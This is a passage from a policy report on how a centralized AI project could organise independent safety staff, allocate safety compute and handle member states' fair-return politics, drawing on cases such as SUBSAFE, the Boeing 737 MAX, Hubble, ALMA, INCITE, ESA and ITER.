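The US Navy's program has a longer record. The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that during the submarine's last overhaul, a shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, provided the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard, which implies more than 400 across the submarine.

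Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program whose only purpose is to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in. Three organisationally independent groups share the work. The technical authority sets the requirements and approves any exceptions. Program managers build and repair the submarines, keep to the budget and schedule, and must comply with the requirements. The submarine safety office audits everyone, including headquarters.

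Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, the program manager presents written evidence of compliance to a senior official, who certifies the submarine. The other two groups must attend and agree, and any of the three can halt the process until a problem is resolved. A submarine cannot be certified if the records for a piece of work are missing, even if the shipyard did the work well.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, or one every three years. Sullivan reported that it had lost one since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. Better designs and training probably account for part of the improvement. The SUBSAFE program also weakened for a time. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that success had made staff complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy made the safety office independent in 1985.

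The Navy's safety staff were separate but stayed connected to engineering, because the technical authority consists of expert engineers who own the requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw this as a crucial difference from NASA and noted that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure.

The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It had about 3,200 employees, including 2,200 technical staff, and was the equivalent of a $500 million business. It follows each rocket from design to orbit, does its own analysis in its own laboratories, and sends the Air Force a formal letter confirming that the rocket is ready. The board reported failure rates of 2.9 percent for launches with this review and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The rockets and customers also differed, so the review may not explain the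 whole gap. The staff numbers are still a rough guide to how many people independent checking needs when the checkers repeat the analysis themselves.

A centralized AI project could copy the Navy's division of powers more easily than the Navy's requirements. Engineers know what a sound pipe joint is and how to test one, whereas an official certifying an AI model would have to rely much more on judgement.

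### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, faulty data from one sensor set off flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had certified much of the aircraft on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lacks the staff to check every detail itself. An FAA office of around 40 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees involved in this certification work.

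These employees were embedded staff with formal power. They saw test results before the regulator did and could refuse to approve a design. But Boeing paid them, and since 2009 it had also chosen and managed them, whereas earlier representatives had reported to the FAA. A US House committee that investigated the crashes reported its findings in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and he or she judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the company's authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

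Boeing responded in 2019 by having its engineers report to the company's chief engineer instead of to the heads of its business units. Congress passed a law in 2020 that required the FAA to approve individual representatives and barred companies from interfering with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that the new structure was better, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the order of layoffs, which weakens an engineer's right to refuse a signature.

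The table applies the four questions to these cases.

| Safety staff | Who pays | Who hires and promotes | Who can stop work | Who sees the detail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's shuttle safety staff, 2003 | Mostly the shuttle program | The field centres | In practice, program managers | Program engineers |
| NASA's warrant holders, 2005 | Headquarters | The chief engineer appoints them | Warrant holders, subject to headquarters | Project engineers, some of them also trusted agents |
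| The Navy's SUBSAFE | The Navy, outside program managers' control | Separate parts of the Navy's engineering command | The technical authority, safety office or program manager | Builders and program engineers, who must document it |
| Boeing's authorised staff | Boeing | Boeing | The staff, on the FAA's behalf | The staff themselves |

### How AI laboratories have arranged it

OpenAI has repeatedly created separate safety teams and then dissolved them. Its Superalignment team's compute was never protected, because managers could refuse it chips, and the team had no announced power to stop a product. When OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the company said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its other work. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI,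 took over its alignment work and left for Anthropic three months later.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed a team that advised it on how ready it and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 it dissolved its mission alignment team, a group of six or seven people who had been explaining the company's mission to staff and the public since September 2024. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company, moved the members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Critics saw it as part of a pattern, since OpenAI had closed three such teams in 21 months.

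Alignment researchers who work with the people training the next model may well influence it more than a separate team can. The mission alignment team also did little technical research. But once OpenAI spread the Superalignment researchers across the company, outsiders had no team whose size, compute or departures they could track. If integration had strengthened the work, OpenAI could have shown this by publishing how many people still worked on it and how much compute they had.

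Anthropic's separate safety teams draw on the company's common pool of compute, and some of their members work on unfinished models, as Kutasov's group did. In January 2024 Anthropic announced another team, led by Evan Hubinger, to look for ways the company's alignment methods could fail. That October it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, responsible for compliance with its safety policy. Kaplan had the rank and knowledge to do this well, but the job put him in charge of both research and a check on it. This was a milder form of the conflict the Columbia board found at Johnson.

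Google DeepMind combines the two arrangements. Its researchers said in August 2024 that a single safety and alignment organisation contained one group working on AGI risks and another training the then-current Gemini models to behave safely. A researcher can therefore move between long-term and product work without changing departments, although both groups still answer to the company's management. Separate committees of senior staff review models and projects.

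None of the three laboratories appears to have published a rule that stops its executives from moving a safety team's staff or chips to other work. Their safety teams are separate departments without guaranteed resources, so the dissolution of Superalignment is poor evidence about how a team with that guarantee would have fared.

### What each arrangement loses

A separate safety directorate can lose touch with the technical work. AI developers change their training code and data constantly, and a researcher outside the team may hear about a change only after the model has finished training. Capability managers may stop inviting the directorate to meetings if they expect it to object. Ambitious engineers may avoid joining it if people who work on the main models get promoted faster. After a few years the directorate could have a full budget and no influence, as in the simulations where NASA's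 technical authority collapsed.

Safety staff embedded in technical teams lose time for safety work and freedom to choose it. If a release is due in three weeks, their manager can ask them to help finish it, and each request will seem reasonable. Managers will also tend to choose safety work that makes the next model more useful, so embedded researchers will probably produce more spillover into capabilities. They may also come to share the team's assumptions. Before the Columbia accident, Shuttle engineers had seen foam strike the orbiter for 22 years and had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

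Losing a safety directorate is also more visible than losing embedded safety staff. A chief executive can abolish a directorate quickly unless a treaty or law protects it, but journalists and member governments will notice. Managers can absorb embedded staff into other work over several years without announcing anything.

Giving safety staff the power to stop work carries its own risks. Dulac and colleagues listed four ways in which NASA's authority could fail: it could approve something unsafe, block something safe, decide too slowly, or make good decisions that had no effect on the design. It would also lose the support it needed to survive if it blocked safe work or decided slowly. An AI project should therefore track how many dangers its safety staff catch, how many of their objections later prove unfounded, and how long each decision takes.

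### Which tasks belong where

NASA and the Navy both ended up with mixed designs: technical experts work near the engineers but get their funding and authority from elsewhere. A centralized project could do the same by having the safety directorate hire, pay and promote the people it places in the training teams. The team leader would direct their daily work and comment on their performance, but could not reassign them. They could return to the directorate after two years, which would keep the directorate's knowledge current and stop them from depending on one manager's goodwill. The Navy's nuclear propulsion program rotates headquarters staff into field posts for similar reasons. It also gives its director a term of at least eight years.

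| Task | Best place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research on systems several generations ahead | Safety directorate | It will not help the next release, so a training team would keep postponing it |
| Training the next model to behave well | Training team, with staff the directorate pays | It depends on code and data that change every day |
| Setting safety requirements and approving exceptions | Senior engineers outside the program's chain of command | They need technical depth and no stake in the schedule |
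| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Separate review office with full access to the model | The builders should not grade their own work |
| Running monitors on AI systems in use | Operations team, with audits by the review office | Someone must respond within minutes |

Suppose the project has 200 safety staff and assigns 100 to research in the directorate, 60 to the training teams and 40 to requirements and review. If team leaders take a fifth of the embedded staff's time for capability work, safety loses the equivalent of 12 people, or 6 percent of its workforce. If all 200 worked in the training teams, it would lose 40.

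The directorate could also give each embedded researcher an allowance of safety chips. At 100 chips each, the 60 researchers would bring 6,000 chips, which would give team leaders a reason to want the researchers on their teams. Team leaders would also have a reason to use those chips for capability work, so larger experiments should need the directorate's approval, and the project should log each job against the safety budget.

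The review office needs the most protection, because managers who can overrule it may let a dangerous model through. It matters less if the other staff lose an argument about one model. The office should be able to withhold approval for a training run or release until the project resolves its objection, and any appeal should go to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. It also needs enough researchers and chips to repeat important tests, because an office that can only read the training team's slides would be in much the same position as the shuttle's safety staff in 2003.

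How much separation a project needs depends on its design. Forethought's consortium should employ the reviewers itself, because letting the company it hires certify its own models would reproduce Boeing's arrangement. MAGIC mixes safety and development work, which makes a separate research directorate less useful. It also makes an independent review office more useful, since no rival laboratory would be checking the researchers' assumptions. The European Future AI Initiative will start small and may not be able to staff three separate groups. It could embed most of its safety researchers in the technical teams at first and have the member governments pay for a small review office outside the laboratory's management.

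## Who should decide which safety projects get the machines?

A safety directorate with its own chips still has to choose which of its researchers' projects get them. In the earlier example, a 5 percent share of a 400,000-chip project gives safety 20,000 chips, and retraining one frontier model would occupy all of them for 234 days. Managers could pick the projects, researchers could judge one another's proposals, or teams could buy chip-hours with internal budgets.

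Supercomputer centres and observatories mostly rely on researchers' judgements to allocate time, and they follow similar steps. The facility issues a call for proposals, and its engineers check whether each project would work on the machine. Experts then rank the proposals by scientific merit, a committee or director divides the time, and the winners report on how they used it.

### Supercomputers

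The US Department of Energy owns two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, and its INCITE program allocates up to 60 percent of their time. The Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier reports that researchers submitted 143 proposals for 2026, requesting 141 million node-hours (a node is one of the linked computers that make up the machine) (OLCF, 2026). INCITE gave time to 75 projects, or 52 percent. Two years earlier it approved 75 of 108 proposals, or 69 percent, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*.

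In the INCITE program, an international panel for each discipline judges the science. Staff at the computing facilities separately judge whether a project is technically ready, and an awards committee combines the assessments. INCITE also sets aside 10 percent of its computing time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, who might otherwise lose out to established teams.

The INCITE process is slow. Applications for 2026 were due by 16 June 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access*, and winners could not start until 2026. Projects may run for one to three years, so some could still be running in late 2028 on computing time requested in mid-2025.

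The department also has its own program, which gets 10 to 30 percent of each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). When INCITE takes its full share, another 10 to 30 percent remains. Each facility's director can give this remaining time to urgent work or to test runs that help a team prepare a larger request.

### Telescopes

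Competition for telescopes is much tougher. Astronomers submitted 780 proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope's observing year from November 2026 to October 2027, requesting 20,487 orbits (Hamanowicz 2026, *HST Cycle 34*). STScI, the institute that runs Hubble's science program, offers at most 2,700, or one for every 7.6 requested (*Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34*). It reserves half the orbits for small requests, a quarter for medium ones and a quarter for large ones. Medium requests face the most competition, at 9.3 to 1.

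Larger requests for Hubble time get more scrutiny. Peeples (2026), in *HST Cycle 34 External Panelist Orientation*, explains that in some fields reviewers grade requests of up to 15 orbits without meeting. Panels discuss most medium-sized requests by video, and a committee of senior reviewers considers those of 75 orbits or more. More than 200 astronomers take part and spend 30 to 45 minutes on each proposal. The deadline was 16 April 2026. STScI planned to announce the results in late July and start the observing year on 1 November, six and a half months after the deadline. Astronomers with urgent requests can ask the director for time all year round.

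ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, received so many proposals that it changed who reviews them. In April it received a record 1,843 proposals, requesting more than 37,000 hours (ALMA, 2026). European astronomers asked for 10.2 times the time available to them (ESO, *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics*, 2026). Since 2021, every team that applies has had to supply a reviewer. Each reviewer ranks ten other teams' proposals from strongest to weakest, then reads the other reviewers' anonymous comments and may change the ranking (Corvillón, *ALMA Proposal Review*, 2026). Reviewing ten proposals would take five to seven and a half hours at the pace of Hubble's reviewers. A separate committee handles the largest requests.

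### How good are the judgements?

Reviewers often disagree. ALMA compared its old panels with the new system, using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. Under the new system, about 26 percent of proposals received the best possible rank from one of their ten reviewers and the worst from another. If all ten had ranked at random, this would have happened to 41 percent (1 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰), so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

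Panel meetings reduced disagreement only a little. Before discussion, panel members disagreed about as much as ALMA's separate reviewers do now. After discussion, the spread of their ranks was 9 percent smaller than under the new system. The two systems also favoured similar kinds of proposals. These results are a good reason to skip meetings for small requests, but ALMA did not measure whether either system led to better science, so both could be equally bad at predicting it.

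Anonymity seems to have made reviews fairer. Since 2018, Hubble's reviewers have ranked proposals without knowing who wrote them, and have checked a team's expertise only afterward. Proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women in most earlier rounds, but slightly less often in the first anonymous round. At ALMA, proposals from highly experienced astronomers ranked above average until the observatory made its reviews anonymous. But ALMA changed its reviewers at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to anonymity.

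Panels may also avoid unusual ideas. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, published by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues in 2016, 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals and gave lower scores to the more novel ones and to those closer to their own expertise. The experiment did not track which projects succeeded, so some of the low scores may have been right. A panel can fund many subjects and still choose the most conventional project in each, so the wide range of subjects among ALMA's top-ranked proposals doesn't show that its panels are open to unusual ideas.

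Some funders therefore use partial lotteries. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund any that are clearly outstanding, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for small grants for unconventional research since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation does so when its panels can't separate proposals of similar quality. The argument for drawing lots is that reviewers' rankings are imprecise. Suppose one reviewer's rank for a proposal typically differs from its true average rank by 2.5 places. The mean of ten reviews then has an error of about 0.8 places, and the mean of three has an error of 1.4. Choosing between two proposals half a place apart is therefore partly luck, and an open draw at least keeps a panel's prejudices out of the choice.

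### Why safety compute is harder to share out

AI models change much faster than telescopes. If a new model arrived every two months, a team that waited six and a half months for its chips would start work three models behind. By the end of a one-year award, its plan would be nine models out of date. A project could instead hold application rounds every three months and let teams switch to a newer model without applying again.

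Secrecy also makes outside review harder. A proposal to test the newest model might describe how engineers trained it or how to break its safeguards. Hubble's reviewers must keep proposals confidential too, but a leaked observing plan does little damage. A centralized AI project could split each proposal into an open part for outside experts and a secret annex for reviewers with clearance. The outside experts could judge whether the question matters and whether the method makes sense, but they might miss a flaw that only shows up in the annex.

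The people in the project who know most about the newest models will often work on capabilities. They may prefer safety projects that also make models more useful, and they stand to gain any chips that safety doesn't use. Following INCITE's division of labour, capability engineers could check whether an experiment will run and whether its estimate of chip-hours is reasonable, while safety researchers and outside experts rank the proposals. The engineers would have to explain any technical objection in writing, so that they couldn't use the check to block projects they dislike.

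ALMA's system, in which applicants rank each other's proposals, would not transfer well to a small organisation. Each ALMA reviewer ranks ten of about 1,800 rival proposals, so marking them down hardly improves the reviewer's own chances. If only 20 teams applied for a project's safety chips, each reviewer would rank ten of 19 rivals and could gain a lot by ranking them unfairly low. Anonymity would be weaker too, because 200 researchers in one organisation would usually recognise each other's work.

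### Compute for researchers outside

Several public bodies and charities already give compute to outside safety researchers, on a much smaller scale. *CAIS Compute Cluster*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes a free cluster of 80 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, with more than 150 active users. That is about half a chip per researcher, yet they have produced about 100 papers with it. The Center has stopped accepting outside applications. According to its application form, which gives the cluster's size as 256 chips, limited capacity had already led it to give priority to professors.

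The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which offers money and cloud computing. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applicants entered the first round. AISI shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans, and chose 60 after expert reviews, at most 7.5 percent of applicants. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and winners announced their awards in February 2026. AISI said a second round would open that summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers can't easily build a team around compute that may not be available the following year.

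The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is faster and more regular. It gives researchers time on government clusters and on services donated by companies, and has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, according to the National Science Foundation, which coordinates it. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that applicants write at most three pages and can apply at any time. At least two reviewers read each request, and successful applicants hear within three months. A team that only wants to test its code can ask for a start-up allocation of up to three months, and NAIRR reviews these requests within two weeks.

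NAIRR covers all AI research, so safety projects compete with work on medicine and engineering. Its government clusters have about 1,360 H100-generation chips. Users must make their results public, which would rule out much work on a frontier developer's secret models. Donated services are also unreliable. In January 2026, NAIRR listed the cloud offerings of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

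Nvidia made a larger offer in October 2026, promising British researchers $250 million worth of compute for AI safety and security over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) names an Oxford-led laboratory, a project led by University College London, and Imperial College London among the recipients. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, $50 million a year buys 17 to 33 million chip-hours, or 1,900 to 3,800 chips running all year. That is 10 to 19 percent of the safety compute in the 400,000-chip example. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet settled which cloud companies would supply the capacity or on what terms. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that Nvidia also had not explained how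 the institutions would divide the compute.

Outsiders who are given chips still lack access to a frontier developer's unreleased models and training code. A centralized project could give that access to visiting researchers who work under its security rules, and could let others run experiments remotely on older models.

### A worked split

A centralized project could combine yearly programs with quick grants and a reserve, as the supercomputer centres do. The table divides the 20,000 safety chips from the earlier example and keeps the allowance of 100 chips for each of the 60 safety researchers inside the training teams.

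| Pool | Share of safety compute | Chip-hours per year | Who decides | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances for embedded researchers | 30% | 53 million | The researcher | None |
| Long programs | 40% | 70 million | A panel, every three months | Six weeks |
| Fast small grants | 15% | 26 million | Two reviewers | One week |
| Director's reserve | 15% | 26 million | The head of the safety directorate | One day |

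The long programs would have 17.5 million chip-hours to allocate each quarter. Suppose 20 teams each ask for 2.3 million, enough to train one model with a hundred times Geodesic's compute. The panel can fund seven, so it could choose the best four, reject the weakest ten, and draw lots among the other six for the remaining three places. Over two years, the draws would produce 24 winners and 24 losers of similar quality. Comparing their later results would help show how much the extra compute achieved, without a separate trial.

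Retraining one frontier model would use the whole pool for long programs for more than a year and a half. The panel shouldn't be able to commit that much by itself. The project's directors should make decisions of that size, and they could lend the safety directorate extra chips.

If fast grants had a limit of 50,000 chip-hours, the pool would cover about 525 full-size grants a year, or ten a week. Each would provide enough compute for two models of Geodesic's size. If two reviewers each spent 30 to 45 minutes on every grant, reviews would take 525 to 790 hours a year, which is less than four hours for each of the project's 200 safety researchers. Setting aside a tenth of the pool for outsiders would give them 2.6 million chip-hours a year, almost four times what an 80-chip cluster can supply.

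The reserve is for surprises, such as a dangerous flaw that someone finds shortly before a release. It could also supply compute for safety work on each new model during a waiting period like Anthropic's. Using all 20,000 chips for 14 days takes 6.7 million chip-hours, so the reserve would run out during the fourth waiting period. With six new models a year, the director would have to use fewer chips each time or borrow chips from the capability teams.

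The reserve chips should stay in use between emergencies. Other safety teams could use them for jobs that save their progress often and can stop at short notice. The directorate should also take back machine time that a long program doesn't use, since a team that overestimated its needs would otherwise keep chips from a team in the queue.

### Managers and internal prices

Managers can decide in an afternoon, and they know which results the project needs before its next decision. They can also stop a failing experiment early, while a panel may not review it again for months. But a manager who also answers for capability progress can repeatedly turn down safety requests, as reportedly happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. A manager in a separate safety directorate would not have that conflict, but could still put too much into one favourite theory. A panel with varied members is more likely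 to keep several lines of research going, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, so it makes sense to limit the director's personal choices to the reserve.

Internal prices leave more of the choice to the research teams. In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction at Harvard in which researchers used an artificial currency to bid for hours on a shared computer, with more important projects receiving more of the currency. Google engineers reported in 2009 that they had tried regular auctions of computing capacity among the company's own teams. Higher prices for crowded data centres led teams to move work to emptier ones.

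Each safety team could receive a budget of chip-hours and trade with the others. Suppose two teams get a million each, but one does mostly theory and needs only 200,000 this quarter. It could trade the other 800,000 for chip-hours next year, when it expects to test its ideas. Without trade, it might run pointless experiments to avoid getting a smaller budget next time. Teams could also decide for themselves how to divide their chip-hours between AI researchers and experiments.

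Prices work badly for research that helps everyone. A better test for deception might benefit all 40 teams in a division, but no single team would want to pay for it alone, so the panel would still need to fund such work directly. Large experiments are also hard to supply through many small purchases, because they need thousands of chips at once and the last few sellers could demand a very high price.

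If safety teams could sell chip-hours to capability teams, a guaranteed safety share would quickly stop protecting compute for safety work. A safety team short of engineers might sell half its compute to a capability team in return for engineering help, and each such deal could look sensible to both sides. To prevent this, the project could let safety teams buy compute from capability teams but not sell it to them.

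Prices within the safety division would then show how scarce compute was. If spare chip-hours sold for almost nothing for several quarters, the division would probably need more researchers before it needed more chips. Persistently high prices would be evidence that the division needed a larger share of the project's compute, provided teams could not raise their budgets by bidding more.

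## How would member states' budget politics affect the share?

The governments that pay for a joint AI project will each want some of the money to come back as work for their own companies and researchers. European officials call this principle *juste retour*, or fair return: a member state should get contracts in proportion to what it pays in. The European Space Agency (ESA) turns the principle into a number. ESA calculates a return coefficient for each member and aims for a value of 1:

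return coefficient = state's share of the value of all contracts ÷ state's share of all contributions

Suppose an AI project collects €1 billion a year and spends €800 million of it on contracts. One member pays 15 percent of the budget, or €150 million, but its companies and institutes win only 10 percent of the contracts, or €80 million. Its coefficient is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. To raise it to 1, the project would have to move €40 million of contracts to that member from other countries. If safety research accounts for €80 million of contracts, all in other countries, moving half of them would be enough, and managers may well find that easier than moving a data centre.

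### Four ways to pay in

About 20 percent of ESA members' contributions fund compulsory activities, mainly the science program, and each state's share depends on its GDP. The other 80 percent fund optional programs, where each state decides whether to join and how much to pay. Italy, for example, funded 70 percent of the Vega rocket, and its companies won the largest contracts, according to FlightGlobal's *Calls made for flexibility and reduced political interference in space contracts*. ESA calculates returns for each program as well as overall, and a surplus in one program can't offset a deficit in another. It gives more weight to technologically interesting work and audits companies to check which country they really belong to.

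CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sets contributions by national income and has looser return rules. If the lowest bidder for a supply contract comes from a state with good returns, CERN can offer the contract to a bidder from a state with poor returns, provided that bidder came within 20 percent of the lowest price and agrees to match it. The rule applies to purchasing, and scientific committees choose the experiments.

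ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, receives much of its income as parts. Europe owes 45.46 percent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States owe 9.09 percent each. According to the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*, each member has its own agency, which employs its own staff and buys the parts from industry. In 2024, members owed €386 million in cash and delivered parts with an agreed value of €216 million, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). These figures don't support Nuclear Engineering International's claim that members deliver little money in practice.

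EuroHPC, the EU's joint venture for supercomputers, gives its members computing time in return for their funding. The EU paid for about half of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and controls half of its time. The countries that paid for the rest divide the other half in proportion to their contributions.

| Body | How members pay | What they get back |
|---|---|---|
| ESA | By GDP for compulsory activities, by choice for optional programs | Contracts in proportion to payments, program by program |
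| CERN | By national income | Some preference in purchasing if their returns are low |
| ITER | Fixed shares, in parts, cash and staff | Work on the parts they supply |
| EuroHPC | National and EU money for each machine | Computing time in proportion to payments |

### What return rules cost

The best-documented case is Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009), the phase was running five years late and its estimated cost had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. Member states had delayed decisions in order to protect their national industries. Governments had also agreed among themselves where the main contractor would have its headquarters and which companies would do which work. The European Space Agency reported that "self-imposed industrial distribution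 constraints", rather than cost and speed, had driven the choice of subcontractors. The partners also chose to build two identical control centres, splitting the main functions between Germany and Italy, instead of one working centre and one spare.

ESA eventually took over the main contractor's job. It put the cost of the reorganisation at €544 million, more than half of the overrun, with €350 million for the new industrial arrangements and €194 million for its own expenses. But the auditors also blamed weak competition, poor management and a late start, so the return rules can't account for the whole amount.

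ITER has had similar trouble. South Korea made four of the nine sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel and Europe is making the other five, so two sets of manufacturers had to learn to build the same unusual object. A 2016 review found that trust between the central organisation and the members' agencies was "still not deep", according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*. Europe's agency had "cumbersome" decision-making, according to a consultant's report described in Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013). The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) puts the cost increase at $10.4 billion on an original $10 billion, and full operation has slipped to 2039. Some of this has nothing to do with national shares, such as the roughly $1 billion added by changing the material of the reactor's inner wall.

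Economists object that return rules allocate work by contractors' country instead of efficiency. Zervos (2018) makes this argument about ESA in *European Policies and the Space Industry Value Chain*, and adds that ESA's fixed-price contracts are often not fully fixed. In 2005 ESA placed 778 contracts and 353 work orders, but issued more than 2,300 notices changing contract terms. Zervos can't say how much the return rules add to costs, because ESA publishes only the data that all its members agree to release.

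In 2024 an EU report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for ending geographical return. European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy* quotes the report's argument that Europe's rocket programs failed to react to new technology partly because of this system. The report also blamed complex decision-making and the lack of a preference for European suppliers.

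### Why governments keep them

The usual defence is that members would pay less without a guaranteed return. ESPI, a space-policy think tank that ESA helped to found, points out in its *Director's Perspective September 2024* (2024) that more than half of European industrial activity in space runs through ESA. It criticises the Draghi report for proposing to remove this funding without a plan to replace it. Zervos agrees that the rule helps national politicians justify spending on joint programs. In *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, the industry association Eurospace calls for faster procurement but also wants to protect members' investments, especially those of members with young space industries.

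ESPI and Eurospace both have ties to the present system, and neither shows how much governments would pay under another one. But governments watch their returns closely. The British *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report* credits the UK Space Agency with a "concerted and successful effort" to win more contracts and reduce the country's deficit.

ESA has discussed a compromise for a new rocket competition. Companies would form whatever teams suited the work, and member states would then adjust their contributions to match the contracts their companies won, according to European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*. An AI project could similarly choose its safety teams on merit, then ask the countries that host them to pay more. This would work only if those governments wanted the teams enough to pay for them.

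### Who would defend safety research?

Space agencies can describe their programs to finance ministers in terms of jobs and growth. ESA (2025) estimates that the €16.9 billion its members subscribed in 2022 will generate €22 billion of GDP and €6 billion in taxes, and support more than 260,000 job-years. Safety research would look weak by these measures because it pays for a few hundred researchers and for time on chips the project has already bought, and so needs few factories and building contracts.

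A member can get cheaper access to the project's models in return for its money, but if safety research prevents a catastrophe, every country benefits, including those that paid nothing. A finance minister looking for savings would therefore have little to lose at home by cutting funding for safety research. The minister might still defend the funding if voters were frightened of AI, or if a research institute in the country depended on it.

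That second possibility gives the founders a reason to put safety work in countries whose governments will notice its loss, most obviously those that pay for the project but get no data centre.

### Where the data centres would go

The joint-project designs cover the location of data centres in more detail than the location of safety researchers. Forethought would put half of the consortium's compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The American half would make the project attractive to the US government and take advantage of cheaper electricity. Members could pay in money or in kind. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founders would together hold 15 percent, and later members could buy up to 23 percent.

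Dividing each group's share of compute by its share of equity gives a rough return coefficient for data centres. It is about 0.96 for the United States, 3.3 for the other founders and zero for later members. A country like France, which is not a founder, could invest billions without getting a data centre. Its government would probably ask for something else in return, and a safety institute would be cheap to offer.

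Abecassis and colleagues recommend a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, because researchers need a critical mass of colleagues. They suggest that members could contribute money, chips, data or people and get licences to the models in proportion to their contributions, citing CERN's system of proportional contributions as a guide. One advantage of licences over contracts as a reward is that a member can receive more of them without anyone moving a laboratory.

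Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would raise the money by selling shares in a company to investors around the world, perhaps capped at 20 percent for any one country. Governments could buy shares, which would give them votes and profits. Bostrom would also spread data centres over several countries so that any government, including the American one, would find it harder to expropriate the company. If the United States broke its promises, other host countries could, as a last resort, seize the machines on their territory.

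None of these designs assigns safety research to a particular place. The founders could easily split it too finely if they used it to compensate every country without a data centre. In the earlier example of a project with 200 safety researchers and 20,000 safety chips, nine equal national centres would each have about 22 researchers and 2,200 chips. Retraining one frontier model on a single centre's chips would take almost six years, compared with 234 days on all 20,000.

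Researchers can use chips remotely, so the project could keep its chips together and spread its staff across member states. But that would leave safety researchers far from the teams that train the models. A reasonable compromise is to put one large safety institute in a country without a data centre and have some of its staff work inside the training teams abroad. The host government would have a few hundred skilled jobs to protect, and capability managers would find it harder to absorb an institute in another country than a department in their own building.

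How the project calculates returns would also affect safety work. If safety were a separate program under ESA's rules, each state would expect safety work in proportion to what it paid for safety, which would push the project to split the work among many small centres. If one calculation covered the whole project, managers could use safety contracts to compensate states that have fewer data centres. The founders could avoid both problems by following CERN's approach and applying the return rule only to buildings, power supplies and other ordinary purchases, not to research.

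### Payment in chips and people

A percentage share for safety is harder to calculate when members contribute in kind. ITER credits parts at values the members agreed in advance, in a special unit worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices, and grants the credit only when the supplier reaches a milestone. The Congressional Research Service puts American spending on ITER at more than $2.9 billion from 2007 to 2023. The ITER Organization's accounts put all American contributions up to the end of 2023, including cash, at just under €700 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is adjusted for inflation and includes design work and parts that had not yet earned credit. But a safety share based on what members spend could differ several-fold from one based on agreed values.

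The accounts can also make one member's contribution look like another's. Japan appears to have supplied 19.8 percent of the parts by value and Europe 36.4 percent, but Europe paid for more than half of Japan's total under an arrangement that moved some European work to Japan. Counting that work as European gives Japan 9.3 percent and Europe 46.8 percent, close to what each owes.

An AI project would also face the problem that chips age quickly. Suppose a member's contribution is 10,000 older chips that are 40 percent as fast as the project's other 90,000, and managers assign them all to safety. Safety would have 10 percent of the chips but only 4.3 percent of the computing capacity. If the treaty valued chips at rates fixed at signing, the official share could stay at 10 percent for years.

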